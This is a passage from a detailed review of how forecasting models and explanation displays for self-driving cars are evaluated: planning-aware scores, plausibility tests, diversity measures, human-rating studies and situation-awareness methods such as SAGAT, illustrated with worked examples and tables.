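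Other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car, so their reactions cannot explain why forecast accuracy did not match driving performance here. Tran's dynamics gap is therefore not a complete explanation. Bouzidi and colleagues point to the steadiness of the forecasts as another factor. Among the main models, AutoBot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and MPCC kept replanning in response, while RBMPCC was less affected. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between steadiness and driving performance, but they used different planners.

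This is also a problem for the planning-aware score, because a shared cost function specifies what planners optimize but not which parts of a forecast they use. In the street scene, RBMPCC could prepare for a left turn with a predicted probability of 0.1, whereas MPCC would ignore it. A better forecast of that turn could therefore help RBMPCC but not MPCC.

Some evidence suggests that scores on fixed recordings can still predict driving performance, at least when engineers score the car's own plan. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for complete driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop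 performance across eight systems. However, SafeDrive, a very cautious system, fell from third place to fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises driving too slowly. The paper also cites work by Waymo showing that, within one family of models, lower error on recordings is associated with fewer failures in closed-loop tests, although this relationship does not hold between families.

### Weighing accuracy by the scene

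Da and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most on a quiet motorway, while at a busy intersection a forecast should cover everything that others might do. Their method, ED-Eva, combines a measure of error with a measure of spread and changes the balance from scene to scene:

$$\text{Score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} + (1 - P_c)\cdot(-\text{ADE})$$

$P_c$ is the probability that the scene is critical, as estimated by a neural network called ScenarioNN. The network's input is a graph of the recent movements of the car and its nearest neighbours, with links between those within 5 m of each other. Da and colleagues trained it on simulated traffic. When they tested it on scenes outside its training data, 89% of those it marked as critical were critical, but this figure does not measure how many critical scenes it missed. In one sequence, $P_c$ rose from 0.12 in steady traffic to 0.91 when a vehicle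 that had strayed sped back towards the group.

GAD, short for GMM-Area Diversity, measures how widely the candidate paths spread. At each time step, the method fits a mixture of bell curves to the forecast positions, merges them into one ellipse and computes a number proportional to its area. GAD is the average of these numbers over all time steps. In the paper's illustration, tightly grouped paths have a GAD of 0.056 and widely spread paths have a GAD of 0.346.

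Suppose the tight bundle has an average error of 1 m and the wide fan has one of 2 m. In the calm scene, with $P_c = 0.12$, the bundle scores higher, at −0.87 against −1.72 for the fan. In the critical scene, with $P_c = 0.91$, the fan scores higher, at 0.13 against −0.04 for the bundle. The balance also depends on the units, because the formula adds an area to a distance.

Da and colleagues ran three forecasting models with one planner on 9,059 real driving scenes. For each model, they calculated how well each score correlated with driving performance across the scenes. Errors have a minus sign here, so a sensible score should have a positive correlation:

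| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| −minFDE | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| GAD alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

ED-Eva is the only score whose correlation with driving performance has the expected sign for all three models. Higher ED-Eva scores also went with fewer collisions and smoother driving, though again weakly. When Da and colleagues removed ScenarioNN, the sign was no longer consistent across the models, so the changing balance matters.

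The correlations are small, and one of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in driving performance. Da and colleagues reply that it matters more for a score to rank cases correctly than to fit a straight line, and ED-Eva also led on a ranking measure. The negative correlations for ADE are odd, since they mean the car drove better where forecasts were worse. Free-flowing traffic may explain this, because fast vehicles produce large errors in metres and also let the car make good progress.

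These results compare scenes, but the method is meant for choosing between forecasting models. Three models are too few to show whether it does this well, and all the reported correlations come from a single planner. GAD also rewards spread in any direction, so a model could raise its score in critical scenes by scattering paths everywhere. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to what a vehicle could physically reach at the legal speed. ED-Eva would still give A and B the same score, because both are single-path forecasts for the same scene, with the same error and no spread between paths.

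### Useful to the planner, confusing to a person

Suppose a planner tends to leave too little room for oncoming traffic. A developer who tuned the forecasting model purely for better driving might produce one that places every oncoming car half a metre too close to the centre line. The planner would then leave more room, and the car would drive better. But a safety driver watching the forecasts on a screen would see car after car drifting towards her and couldn't tell which to worry about.

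That model is invented, but the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues show that less accurate forecasts can lead to equally good or better driving. A reduced version of AutoBot had twice the error of the original but scored slightly higher with RBMPCC (0.805 versus 0.790). In rare cases, the car drove better with a model's forecasts than with the real future.

People seem to share some of the judgements behind these scores. Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of clips with different detection errors and asked which errors were more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with the planner-based score rather than a standard one. But some comments, such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the car), suggested that workers had mistaken a false detection for a real collision, and so could pick the more dangerous clip without understanding the car's error.

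Ivanovic and Pavone ask for an interpretable score, meaning one that engineers can make sense of when comparing models. A planning-aware score or a closed-loop test can help an engineer choose a forecasting model for a particular planner, but a passenger can't use either to find out whether the car is about to brake for the oncoming driver.

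## Plausibility: whether a forecast looks right to a person

A passenger can't run a planner, and nobody can calculate a forecast's displacement error until the three seconds are over. But anyone who sees a forecast on a screen can judge straight away whether it looks reasonable. A forecast is *plausible* to the extent that it does, whether or not it turns out to be right. (An explanation can also look right without giving the car's real reasons, which is a problem of faithfulness.)

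"Implausible" can mean that nothing could physically move that way, that the movement doesn't fit the road or the traffic rules, or that people don't behave like that. A forecast can fail one of these standards and meet another, as some forecasts for the oncoming car in the street scene show:

| Forecast for the oncoming car | Physically possible? | Fits the road and the rules? | What drivers usually do? |
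|---|---|---|---|
| A, a little slow in its own lane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slightly over the speed limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| B, drifting into the opposite lane | Yes | No | No |
| Stops within half a metre | No | Yes | No |

### Tests of physics and roads

Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, measure what share of a model's candidate paths are *admissible*. A path has to pass three tests:

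- Every position is on the drivable part of the map.
- Over its last three positions, the path points within 90° of the direction of the lane it is in.
- Its acceleration along the road is between −2 and 1.47 m/s², the range that the researchers use for normal driving.

Forecast A passes all three tests. Forecast B stays on the road but fails the direction test. If the forecast gives ten positions a second, B's last three positions are in the self-driving car's lane, with headings about 174° from that lane's direction. Admissibility therefore distinguishes two forecasts with the same displacement error.

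The acceleration test measures whether driving is ordinary, and its limit is much stricter than what a car can physically do. A driver who brakes for a dog may slow down at 6 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road, but a correct forecast of this braking would fail the test.

*Physical Plausibility-aware Trajectory Prediction via Locomotion Embodiment* (Taketsugu, Oba and colleagues, 2025) uses a physics simulator to test forecasts for pedestrians. Software tries to make a simulated human figure, whose joints have limited range and strength, walk along a path from a given starting pose and speed. The plausibility score is a reward based on how closely the figure follows the path, how naturally it moves and how little energy it uses. A turn that makes the figure fall over gets a low score. The score also depends on the starting pose, so a path might be plausible for someone already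 running but not for someone standing with their back to the road. Since the simulation needs details that a camera can't supply, such as how fast each joint is turning, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the reward from the pose, speed and path.

Accurate models don't necessarily produce the most admissible paths. Chen and colleagues tested five models on three-second forecasts from the original Argoverse recordings. HiVT had the smallest best-of-several final error (0.96 m) but the lowest share of admissible paths (81.2%), while TNT had the largest error (1.73 m) and the highest share (86.1%). TNT chooses endpoints along lane centre lines, which helps it pass a test of lane direction. These overall shares give extra weight to difficult scenes. HiVT had the highest admissible share in every category of easy scene, so accuracy and admissibility conflicted mainly in the harder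 ones.

Road users' predicted paths may each be plausible alone but impossible together. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) shows two forecasts with the same final error, one of which has two road users colliding. Yao therefore scores accuracy, diversity and plausibility separately, and measures plausibility with the metrics from Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark.

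### Traffic that behaves like people

A forecast can stay on the road at a sensible acceleration and still not resemble human driving. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) identified some habits of human drivers in recordings from two American motorways, US 101 and the more congested I-80. They then checked whether forecasts from three models reproduced those habits. Each model received 3 seconds of past movement and forecast the next 5, and the researchers analysed only the most likely path.

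CSP-LSTM is a neural network that learns from the tracks of a vehicle and its neighbours. IPBT builds candidate paths from a map, weights them with neural networks, and revises them if the forecast vehicles would collide. BIP-KM lists the goals a vehicle might have, works out a feasible path to each, and compares these paths with what the vehicle has done so far. It forecasts each vehicle without considering the others.

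One habit concerns who goes first when a vehicle joins the motorway. The researchers calculated the joining vehicle's lead as

$$T = \frac{d_h}{v_h} - \frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the merging point, $v$ is speed, $h$ is the vehicle already on the motorway and $m$ is the one joining. If $T$ is positive, the joining vehicle would arrive first at current speeds. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead always went first, and all three models reproduced this pattern almost exactly ($R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). Since BIP-KM did so without considering other vehicles, the result is weak evidence that a model captures how drivers respond to each other.

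The models did worse on two kinds of lane change: moving over to let someone join, which drivers sometimes do, and changing to a faster lane when catching up with the vehicle in front, which they often do.

| | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 5 s (root mean square) | 4.5 m | 5.6 m | 6.2 m |
| Who goes first when merging | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Moving over for joining traffic | Very few forecast | Close to real drivers on I-80, up to 4 s ahead | Partly reproduced |
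| Moving to a faster lane | Largely reproduced on US 101 | Not reproduced on US 101 | Largely reproduced on US 101, overestimated on I-80 |

CSP-LSTM had the lowest error but forecast the fewest lane changes near merging traffic. These lane changes are uncommon, so a model can probably keep its average error low by forecasting that every vehicle will stay in its lane. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask what average error is low enough, because the error doesn't show which behaviours a model has missed.

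Their evidence on courtesy is weaker. They counted every lane change near a merge as potentially courteous, since the recordings don't show motives. Only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on each of two roads) found a significant difference between how often real drivers changed lanes with and without a developing conflict, and one such result in ten could easily be chance.

The researchers also counted how often a forecast brought a vehicle within 0.3 m of another. This generally happened more often in all three models' forecasts than with real drivers. The method may have caused some of these close passes, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't move out of the way.

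### Plausible paths with one missing

Every candidate path in a forecast can look reasonable while the set leaves out something important. Measures of *diversity* test how much the paths differ. Chen and colleagues measure differences in direction and speed separately:

$$\text{AAE} = \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\;\angle(v_i, v_j) \qquad\qquad \text{AMV} = \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\sum_t \Big|\,\lVert v_i^t\rVert - \lVert v_j^t\rVert\,\Big|$$

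Here $v_i$ is the straight line from the start to the end of path $i$, and $v_i^t$ is the path's movement in time step $t$. Average angular expansion (AAE) is the average angle between pairs of paths. Average magnitude variation (AMV) compares how far the paths travel in each time step, after shortening any path that would need too much acceleration.

Suppose a forecast contains the path straight ahead at 10 m per second, and a developer adds either path A or path B. Both end 3 m from where the original path ends, so by a measure based on the distance between endpoints, they are equally different from it. But A adds variety in speed, because it goes in the same direction and differs by 3 m in distance travelled. B differs by only 0.15 m in distance travelled but by 5.7° in direction, so it adds variety in direction.

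Neither measure shows whether the missing possibility matters. One that often does is which car goes first when two cars' routes cross or merge. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft, checks whether a model misses a feasible order. It keeps both cars on their recorded routes and simulates one accelerating gently while the other brakes, then the reverse. An order is feasible if its simulation avoids a collision. The model has missed an outcome if a feasible order appears in none of its candidate futures.

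Hugenholtz found 41 suitable pairs of vehicles in the validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. AgentFormer, a neural network that predicted five futures for each whole scene, missed a feasible order in 69.8% of the time steps examined, but it missed the order that actually occurred in only 10.7%. In the individual cases Hugenholtz examined, the missing order was often very unlikely given the cars' speeds. The measure doesn't account for how likely a feasible order is or how bad it would be to miss it.

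Five futures are also too few to cover every combination in a busy scene. Even a reference model that was given the routes and designed to cover every order missed 18.6%. Some failures were more worrying because a model still predicted the wrong order just before only one order remained possible.

In the street scene, the oncoming driver could turn left in front of the self-driving car or wait until it has passed. If all six candidate paths showed her waiting, nothing on the screen would look wrong. A viewer would have to notice that the left turn was missing, which is probably harder than noticing a car on the wrong side of the road.

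### Asking people to judge

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) showed 12 videos of simulated traffic to 30 experienced drivers, who rated the movements from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". They had to explain any rating below neutral, which is useful because a low rating could refer to physics, traffic rules or human behaviour.

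*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 51 people with backgrounds in transport engineering or related fields rated 12 videos of encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers excluded seven people whose answers looked careless or biased. The other 44 agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.763, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the exclusions may have raised that figure. The raters found the behaviour of the paper's new system more realistic than that of the autopilot in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

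The questionnaire in *PersonaDrive* (2026) separates the standards better. It has one question about whether example paths look "physically natural, without excessive zigzagging" and others about whether they resemble everyday driving.

The raters in these three studies judged simulated traffic or examples from a dataset rather than a car's forecasts of real people. Their answers can show whether a movement looks realistic, but not whether people can tell a good forecast from a bad one before the outcome is known.

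### Plausible but wrong, absurd but right

Suppose a self-driving car forecasts that an oncoming driver will go straight, but she turns left without signalling. Going straight was physically possible, legal and typical of drivers on that road, and it may well have been the best single guess. A passenger who saw the forecast beforehand would have had no reason to object to it, but would have been wrong to conclude from its plausibility that the road ahead would stay clear.

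Suppose the driver has fallen asleep and her car drifts across the road exactly as B forecasts. B's displacement error is zero, while the forecast that she will go straight is 3 m off after three seconds. B still fails the direction test, and most people would probably call it absurd unless they could see her face. A developer who removed every inadmissible path before planning would have removed the planner's only warning of a head-on crash.

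Taketsugu and colleagues offer a filter that discards pedestrian paths below a chosen plausibility score, or keeps the highest-scoring one if they all fall short. They trained the walking software only on plausible combinations of pose and path, because people don't normally make dangerously sharp turns. But the filter could remove a correct forecast of a pedestrian stumbling off the kerb or jumping back from a bicycle, since neither is normal walking. Hugenholtz raises a similar problem with estimating likelihood from recorded traffic, where rare but feasible events may be underrepresented.

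Giving a strange path a low probability is usually safer than deleting it. B would be a reasonable part of a forecast at 0.1%, but at 35% for every oncoming car it would leave the self-driving car almost unable to drive. A rater who sees only the path's line can't tell the two cases apart, so a fair test of plausibility has to show the probabilities too.

### Whether human judgement is a fair standard

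People also make bad forecasts in traffic. In *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?* (2019), Wirth, Krane and colleagues compared people's forecasts of pedestrian movement with those of a neural network. The 32 participants, who all regularly take part in traffic, watched 22 videos from a test vehicle, each about 10 seconds long with one pedestrian marked. After each video, they forecast the pedestrian's movement over the next 2.5 seconds by marking a destination, a direction or a path. For destinations and directions, they also rated their uncertainty from 0 to 100.

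The human and machine forecasts were close. On average, the network was more accurate about destinations and people were slightly better at directions. Both often misjudged how far the pedestrian would go. The participants appeared overconfident, because they stated less uncertainty than the network despite making larger position errors. But this finding depends partly on how the researchers converted the 0–100 scale into a spread in metres, and they tuned that conversion by trial and error.

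Wirth and colleagues assume that people forecast well enough to drive, since people resolve the vast majority of conflicts on the road without a crash. They admit that this is a strong assumption. Their results could mean either that machine forecasts are already good enough to drive with or that poor human forecasting is a major cause of crashes. Drivers also protect themselves by slowing down, leaving room and reacting to each other, so a low crash rate doesn't prove that their forecasts are accurate. The participants, who watched a video and then marked a still image, could do none of these things.

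Human judgement can still reveal faults that the usual scores miss. While training their network, the researchers noticed that its forecasts looked smoother and more intuitive when they penalised the worst error along a path instead of the average error. Three standard scores barely improved. The researchers then divided each forecast into ten rings, each holding 10% of the probability, and checked whether about a tenth of the pedestrians ended up in each ring. The better-looking forecasts passed this calibration test, and the others failed badly. In this case, the forecasts that looked right to the researchers were better, but the researchers were experts comparing many forecasts, not passengers glancing at one.

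Passengers' opinions are the right standard when a designer wants to know whether a display will look strange to them, even if they forecast badly. An engineer who wants to know whether the forecast is good can treat raters' opinions only as evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on how well the raters forecast. The engineer can measure this by asking them for probabilities before they see the outcome, then scoring their answers by the same rule as the model's. If the raters do worse than the model at judging where pedestrians will stop, their objection to a predicted stopping point is a reason to inspect the forecast but not to change it.

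## Comprehensibility: what it means to understand a forecast, and how to test it

A passenger may agree that a forecast looks reasonable, and even read its percentages correctly, and still not know whether the car will brake.

A forecast or explanation is *comprehensible* to the extent that a given person can use it to answer questions about the car correctly in the time available. Anyone who calls a display comprehensible therefore needs to say who is looking at it, what they want to know and how long they have.

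### A person, a question and a time limit

Two passengers in the same car can need different information about what it will do. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a mother and her 15-year-old son taking a robotaxi from an airport in heavy rain. The mother doubts that the car can handle the conditions, and a display of where it and the surrounding vehicles will go next reassures her. Her son is learning to drive and wants to know why the car is moving into the left lane. The display doesn't show the reason, so he also needs a message that the car is preparing for a left turn.

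Researchers can find out which questions matter by letting passengers ask them. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), participants watched simulated drives and typed questions to what they thought was the car, but a researcher wrote the replies.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that the kind of explanation a person needs depends on their expertise and how much time they have. A doctor treating a patient has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Expertise changes how people group information. An engineer may see six candidate paths fanning out from a car as one familiar pattern, while a passenger sees six separate lines.

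### From following a calculation to predicting its result

A related idea in machine learning is *simulatability*. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict version, in which a person can take a model's input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, though he admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He adds that following one prediction can be much easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions before each answer may contain 1,023 different questions in total. He therefore argues that decision trees are not automatically easy to understand, and that a very deep one could be less transparent than a small neural network.

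No passenger could work through the calculations of a modern forecasting network, so this version would make almost every current forecast incomprehensible. Doshi-Velez and Kim instead proposed testing what people can do with an explanation. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real job, such as a safety driver supervising a test vehicle.
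- *Human-grounded* evaluation has people do a simpler version of it, such as predicting a car's next move from video clips.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and calculates a substitute, such as the length of the explanation.

In *forward simulation*, one of their human-grounded tests, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If the car is about to make a mistake, the person has to predict that mistake to be correct.

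*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and takes this as a sign that the person understands why the model behaves as it does. But a commuter whose car slows at the same corner every morning can predict that it will slow there tomorrow without knowing whether it reacts to the corner, a hedge or the speed limit.

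### Predicting the next action

Hase and Bansal found that in some earlier prediction tests the explanation gave away the answer, and that none compared people's predictions with and without explanations of the same examples. They therefore tested people on cases other than the ones explained, measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations, required an answer every time, and chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

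Their 32 participants, all undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, predicted what neural networks would conclude about film reviews and personal income records. Without explanations, they were right 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for income. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and analysed the gains by type of data and type of test. Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance even if no explanation worked. Participants also saw the same examples again with the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains.

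A similar test for a self-driving car might use 20 clips, each of which stops just before the car acts. Viewers say whether the car will brake within the next two seconds. Suppose they are right in 11 clips without an explanation, barely more than the 10 they could expect from guessing. With a display that highlights the road user who most affects the plan, they are right in 15. The gain is

$$\frac{15}{20} - \frac{11}{20} = 0.20$$

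or 20 percentage points. If the answers came from a single viewer, this could easily be luck. Even if every changed answer went from wrong to right, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The researchers would need many viewers, and another group who watched the clips twice without an explanation, to measure the effect of practice.

Now suppose a second explanation is the message "Monitoring all nearby traffic". Viewers are still right in 11 clips, but their average confidence rises from 60% to 85%. Their confidence was close to their accuracy of 55%, and now exceeds it by 30 points. The message has not improved their understanding, and a safety driver who felt that sure might brake too late.

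The 15 correct answers also need a closer look. Suppose the car drives well in 15 of the clips and errs in the other five, for example by braking for a plastic bag or holding its speed when an oncoming car has begun to turn. Several patterns of answers give the same total:

| Correct answers | Car drives well (15 clips) | Car errs (5 clips) | All 20 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 1 | 11 |
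| Highlighting, if it mainly helps when the car drives well | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Highlighting, if it mainly exposes errors | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Ignoring the car and answering what a careful driver would do | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A viewer can score 15 just by knowing how to drive, without knowing anything about the car. Such a viewer would expect the car to decide correctly in every case where it makes an error. A safety driver needs the highlighting to work as it does in the third row, because that is the only row where it helps her anticipate most of the errors.

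Lipton argues that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. People can expect to lose nothing by handing control to a model that fails only where they would fail too, but if it fails where they would have succeeded, there may always be an advantage in keeping a human supervisor. For a car that fails where people would have succeeded, the clips with errors are the ones that test whether a supervisor could do the job.

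Errors are rare in ordinary driving, so 20 clips chosen at random might contain none. Researchers have to look for errors in recordings or provoke them in a simulator. If half the clips then contain errors, the same balance Hase and Bansal used, the careful driver's strategy scores only 50%. The overall score no longer reflects ordinary driving, which is another reason to report scores separately for clips with and without errors.

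Right-or-wrong scoring also doesn't record how far off a wrong answer is. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, but describes an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates were from the correct number. Viewers of a driving clip could similarly mark where they expect the self-driving car to be two seconds later. Someone who expects it to keep moving at 10 m/s will mark a point 20 m ahead. If the car instead brakes at 2.5 m/s², it travels 15 m, so the estimate is 5 m off. This distance, called displacement error, can thus measure how well a person understands the car, although engineers normally use it to measure how well the car forecasts other people's movements.

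### Predicting what a change to the scene would do

The commuter at the corner shows why researchers also need to ask what would happen in a different scene. Suppose the car in the street scene brakes because the oncoming driver might turn left into the driveway. Two passengers predict the braking, but one thinks the car brakes for all oncoming traffic, while the other knows that the driveway matters. If a researcher asks whether the car would brake without the driveway, the first passenger says yes and the second says no.

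Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *counterfactual simulation*. In their version, the person says what change would produce a different output. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 54 people described changes to a traffic scene that would make a car act differently. Such answers are informative but hard to mark, because people may suggest anything. Hase and Bansal made the changes themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do at scale. For a self-driving car, researchers could remove the driveway in a simulator and run the software again to get the correct answer.

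The changed scene may be one that would never occur. Hase and Bansal's software produced film reviews with phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events", which no critic would write. A simulated car that vanishes mid-junction would be just as odd, and the driving software's response might reveal little about how it behaves in normal driving.

The explanation that helped most in this test showed participants a similar past case and the features that made it similar. It raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.6. It did not help when participants had to apply what they learned to new cases. Hase and Bansal suggest that it may work only when people see it beside the case they are judging. If driving displays have the same limitation, a passenger might understand what the car is doing while looking at the screen but be no better at predicting what it will do at the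 next junction.

### Response time

Researchers often record how long people take as well as whether they are right. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which people understood decisions faster and more accurately when the model was a set of independent if-then rules than when it was a list of rules produced by a Bayesian method. If people are faster with one model but more accurate with another, researchers have to decide how much extra time a gain in accuracy justifies.

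In traffic, people have limited time to understand a forecast. Suppose the viewers who got 15 clips right took four seconds per answer. In the street scene, the two cars draw level after three seconds, so a safety driver with the same display would still be working out her answer as they passed. A fairer test would count only correct answers given within a time limit, such as one second.

Laboratory viewers also have no other task to attend to. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studied people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that their situation awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. A display tested on relaxed viewers may therefore seem easier to understand than it would to a driver who also has to watch the road.

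### Questions about the scene

To predict the car, a person also has to know what is happening around it. *Situation awareness* is the usual term for this knowledge. The engineer Mica Endsley set out a theory of it in 1995, and the first two columns of this table give her three levels:

| Level | What the person does | Example in the street scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notices what is there | Is the oncoming car's indicator on? |
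| 2 | Understands what it means | Could that car cross our lane? |
| 3 | Projects what comes next | Where will it be in two seconds, and will our car have slowed down? |

Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. A driver reading a label on a screen may miss another car's indicator, and one trying to remember six candidate paths may forget a pedestrian behind her.

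The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher pauses a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide to the method, describes its use with air traffic controllers, who start each pause by marking the position of every aircraft on a blank map of the sector. The researcher then compares the map with the simulator's record.

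Questions about the future are harder to mark, so the guide calls for an experienced observer to judge the answers. In a driving simulator, researchers could let the scene continue after the pause and see what happens. This works well for questions about the self-driving car, because the software determines its next action, but less well for questions about the oncoming driver, who might reasonably have done something else.

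Stopping a task could change how people do it. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, reports two studies of this and concludes that the pauses were not intrusive. But a researcher cannot pause a drive on a public road. The researcher can ask questions while the car is moving, though the web guide *situation awareness* notes that this leaves time for fewer of them. Answering aloud also gives a safety driver an extra task.

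Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure situation awareness. In the conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), Charles Billings argues that nobody can measure it because it is an abstraction. But he accepts that researchers can measure what an operator knows about particular features of a situation. SAGAT's questions do this, so his objection applies mainly to adding the answers into one "awareness" score. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that there was still no single standard measure for systems under test.

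Another distinction, which Billings credits to Richard Pew, helps identify the cause of a wrong answer. *Ideal* awareness fully matches the real situation, *attainable* awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the available information, and *actual* awareness is what a real person has. Suppose the car predicts a possible left turn but its screen shows only the path straight ahead. Even a perfect observer couldn't tell why the car was braking, so training passengers won't help and the designer has to change the screen. If the screen shows the turn but passengers overlook it, better presentation or training might help.

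A person can answer questions about the scene correctly without understanding the car. For example, a safety driver may know where every pedestrian is but not that the software has missed one. Kaufman and colleagues list "Does the AV see the pedestrian ahead?" among the questions riders are likely to ask. A freeze test for self-driving cars should therefore ask which road users the software has detected as well as which ones are there.

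### Ratings and preferences

It is much cheaper to ask people whether an explanation was clear than to test what they learned from it. Unfortunately, people can't report a gap in their knowledge that they don't know about. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its conclusion. For the income records, the ratings and the gains in accuracy were as follows:

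| Explanation | Average rating | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights showing which features mattered | 5.36 | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| All four other methods combined | 5.10 | +0.3 (±10.3) |
| Anchor: an if-then rule | 4.99 | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Decision boundary: small changes that would reverse the result | 4.61 | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| Prototype: a similar past case | 4.20 | +1.7 (±10.1) |

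The combined explanation had the second-highest rating but almost no effect on accuracy. When the researchers compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test, they found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For the income records, a rating one point higher could go with anything from 2.6 percentage points lower accuracy to 5.3 points higher. That range is wide, and the researchers stress that they have not ruled out a link.

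*UniDrive* is a recent example from driving. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniDrive*, built a system that watches a short video from a car, describes the main hazard, draws a box around it and suggests what to do. They recruited 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 through advertisements on a campus and showed them 30 difficult scenes. For each scene, the participants saw UniDrive's explanation beside one from Video-LLAMA, a general system for describing videos, and chose the better one on three criteria:

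| Criterion | Chose UniDrive | Chose Video-LLAMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Describes the scene more precisely | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Would trust it more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

The study gives good evidence that these drivers preferred UniDrive's explanations to Video-LLAMA's, and a designer choosing between the two could reasonably use that evidence. The study also gives some evidence that UniDrive describes scenes better, since the participants had seen the scenes.

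The UniDrive study asked people to choose between two explanations, which does not establish that anyone understood a self-driving car better. Participants were not asked to predict what a car would do, and could not have been, because UniDrive describes hazards and does not drive. Everyone saw both explanations, so the results can't show whether either was better than none. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a forced choice between explanations as a basic test of face validity, meaning it measures whether the explanations look good to people.

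The trust figures also call for caution. Participants judged UniDrive more trustworthy more often than they judged it more precise, so in at least 5% of the comparisons a participant trusted it more without having judged it more precise. Gao and colleagues argue that participants were responding to more than fluent writing, because the explanations identified the hazard and gave people something to check. They may be right, but the study didn't compare equally fluent explanations with and without these features. In one failure they describe, UniDrive identified a parked vehicle and suggested moving over slightly to pass, when the main hazard was a pedestrian in the car's lane. A preference averaged over 30 scenes can't show whether a driver would catch a mistake like this in time to brake.

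Other studies ask about feelings and intentions. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) asked 232 people about their comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence after they saw correct and incorrect explanations. These measures are right for an operator who wants to know whether passengers feel comfortable. But *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) warns that what people say in an online simulation may not match what they do in a real car, where they could get hurt.

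The wording of a rating question can also give away the desired answer. In a 120-person study of a system called CW-Net, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) avoided asking whether people agreed that the car had stopped for a stopped vehicle. The explanation had just given that reason, so a participant could have agreed without understanding anything.

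### Proxies that need no people

Developers who change their software every week can't run a human study each time, so they may use *proxies*, which are properties of an explanation that a computer can measure. Examples are the number of words, the number of road users mentioned and how much the explanation changes from one moment to the next. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. A tree with at most four questions before each answer contains no more than 15 questions, so a person has a fair chance of following it.

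The value of a proxy depends on the evidence that links it to understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after human experiments have validated the kind of model concerned. Without that evidence, a useless explanation can easily score well. The message "Monitoring all nearby traffic" is four words long and could stay on the screen for an entire journey, so it would score very well for both length and stability. An explanation that changed from "oncoming car going straight" to "oncoming car turning left" would score worse for stability just when the passenger most needed the new information.

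### What people need and what engineers report

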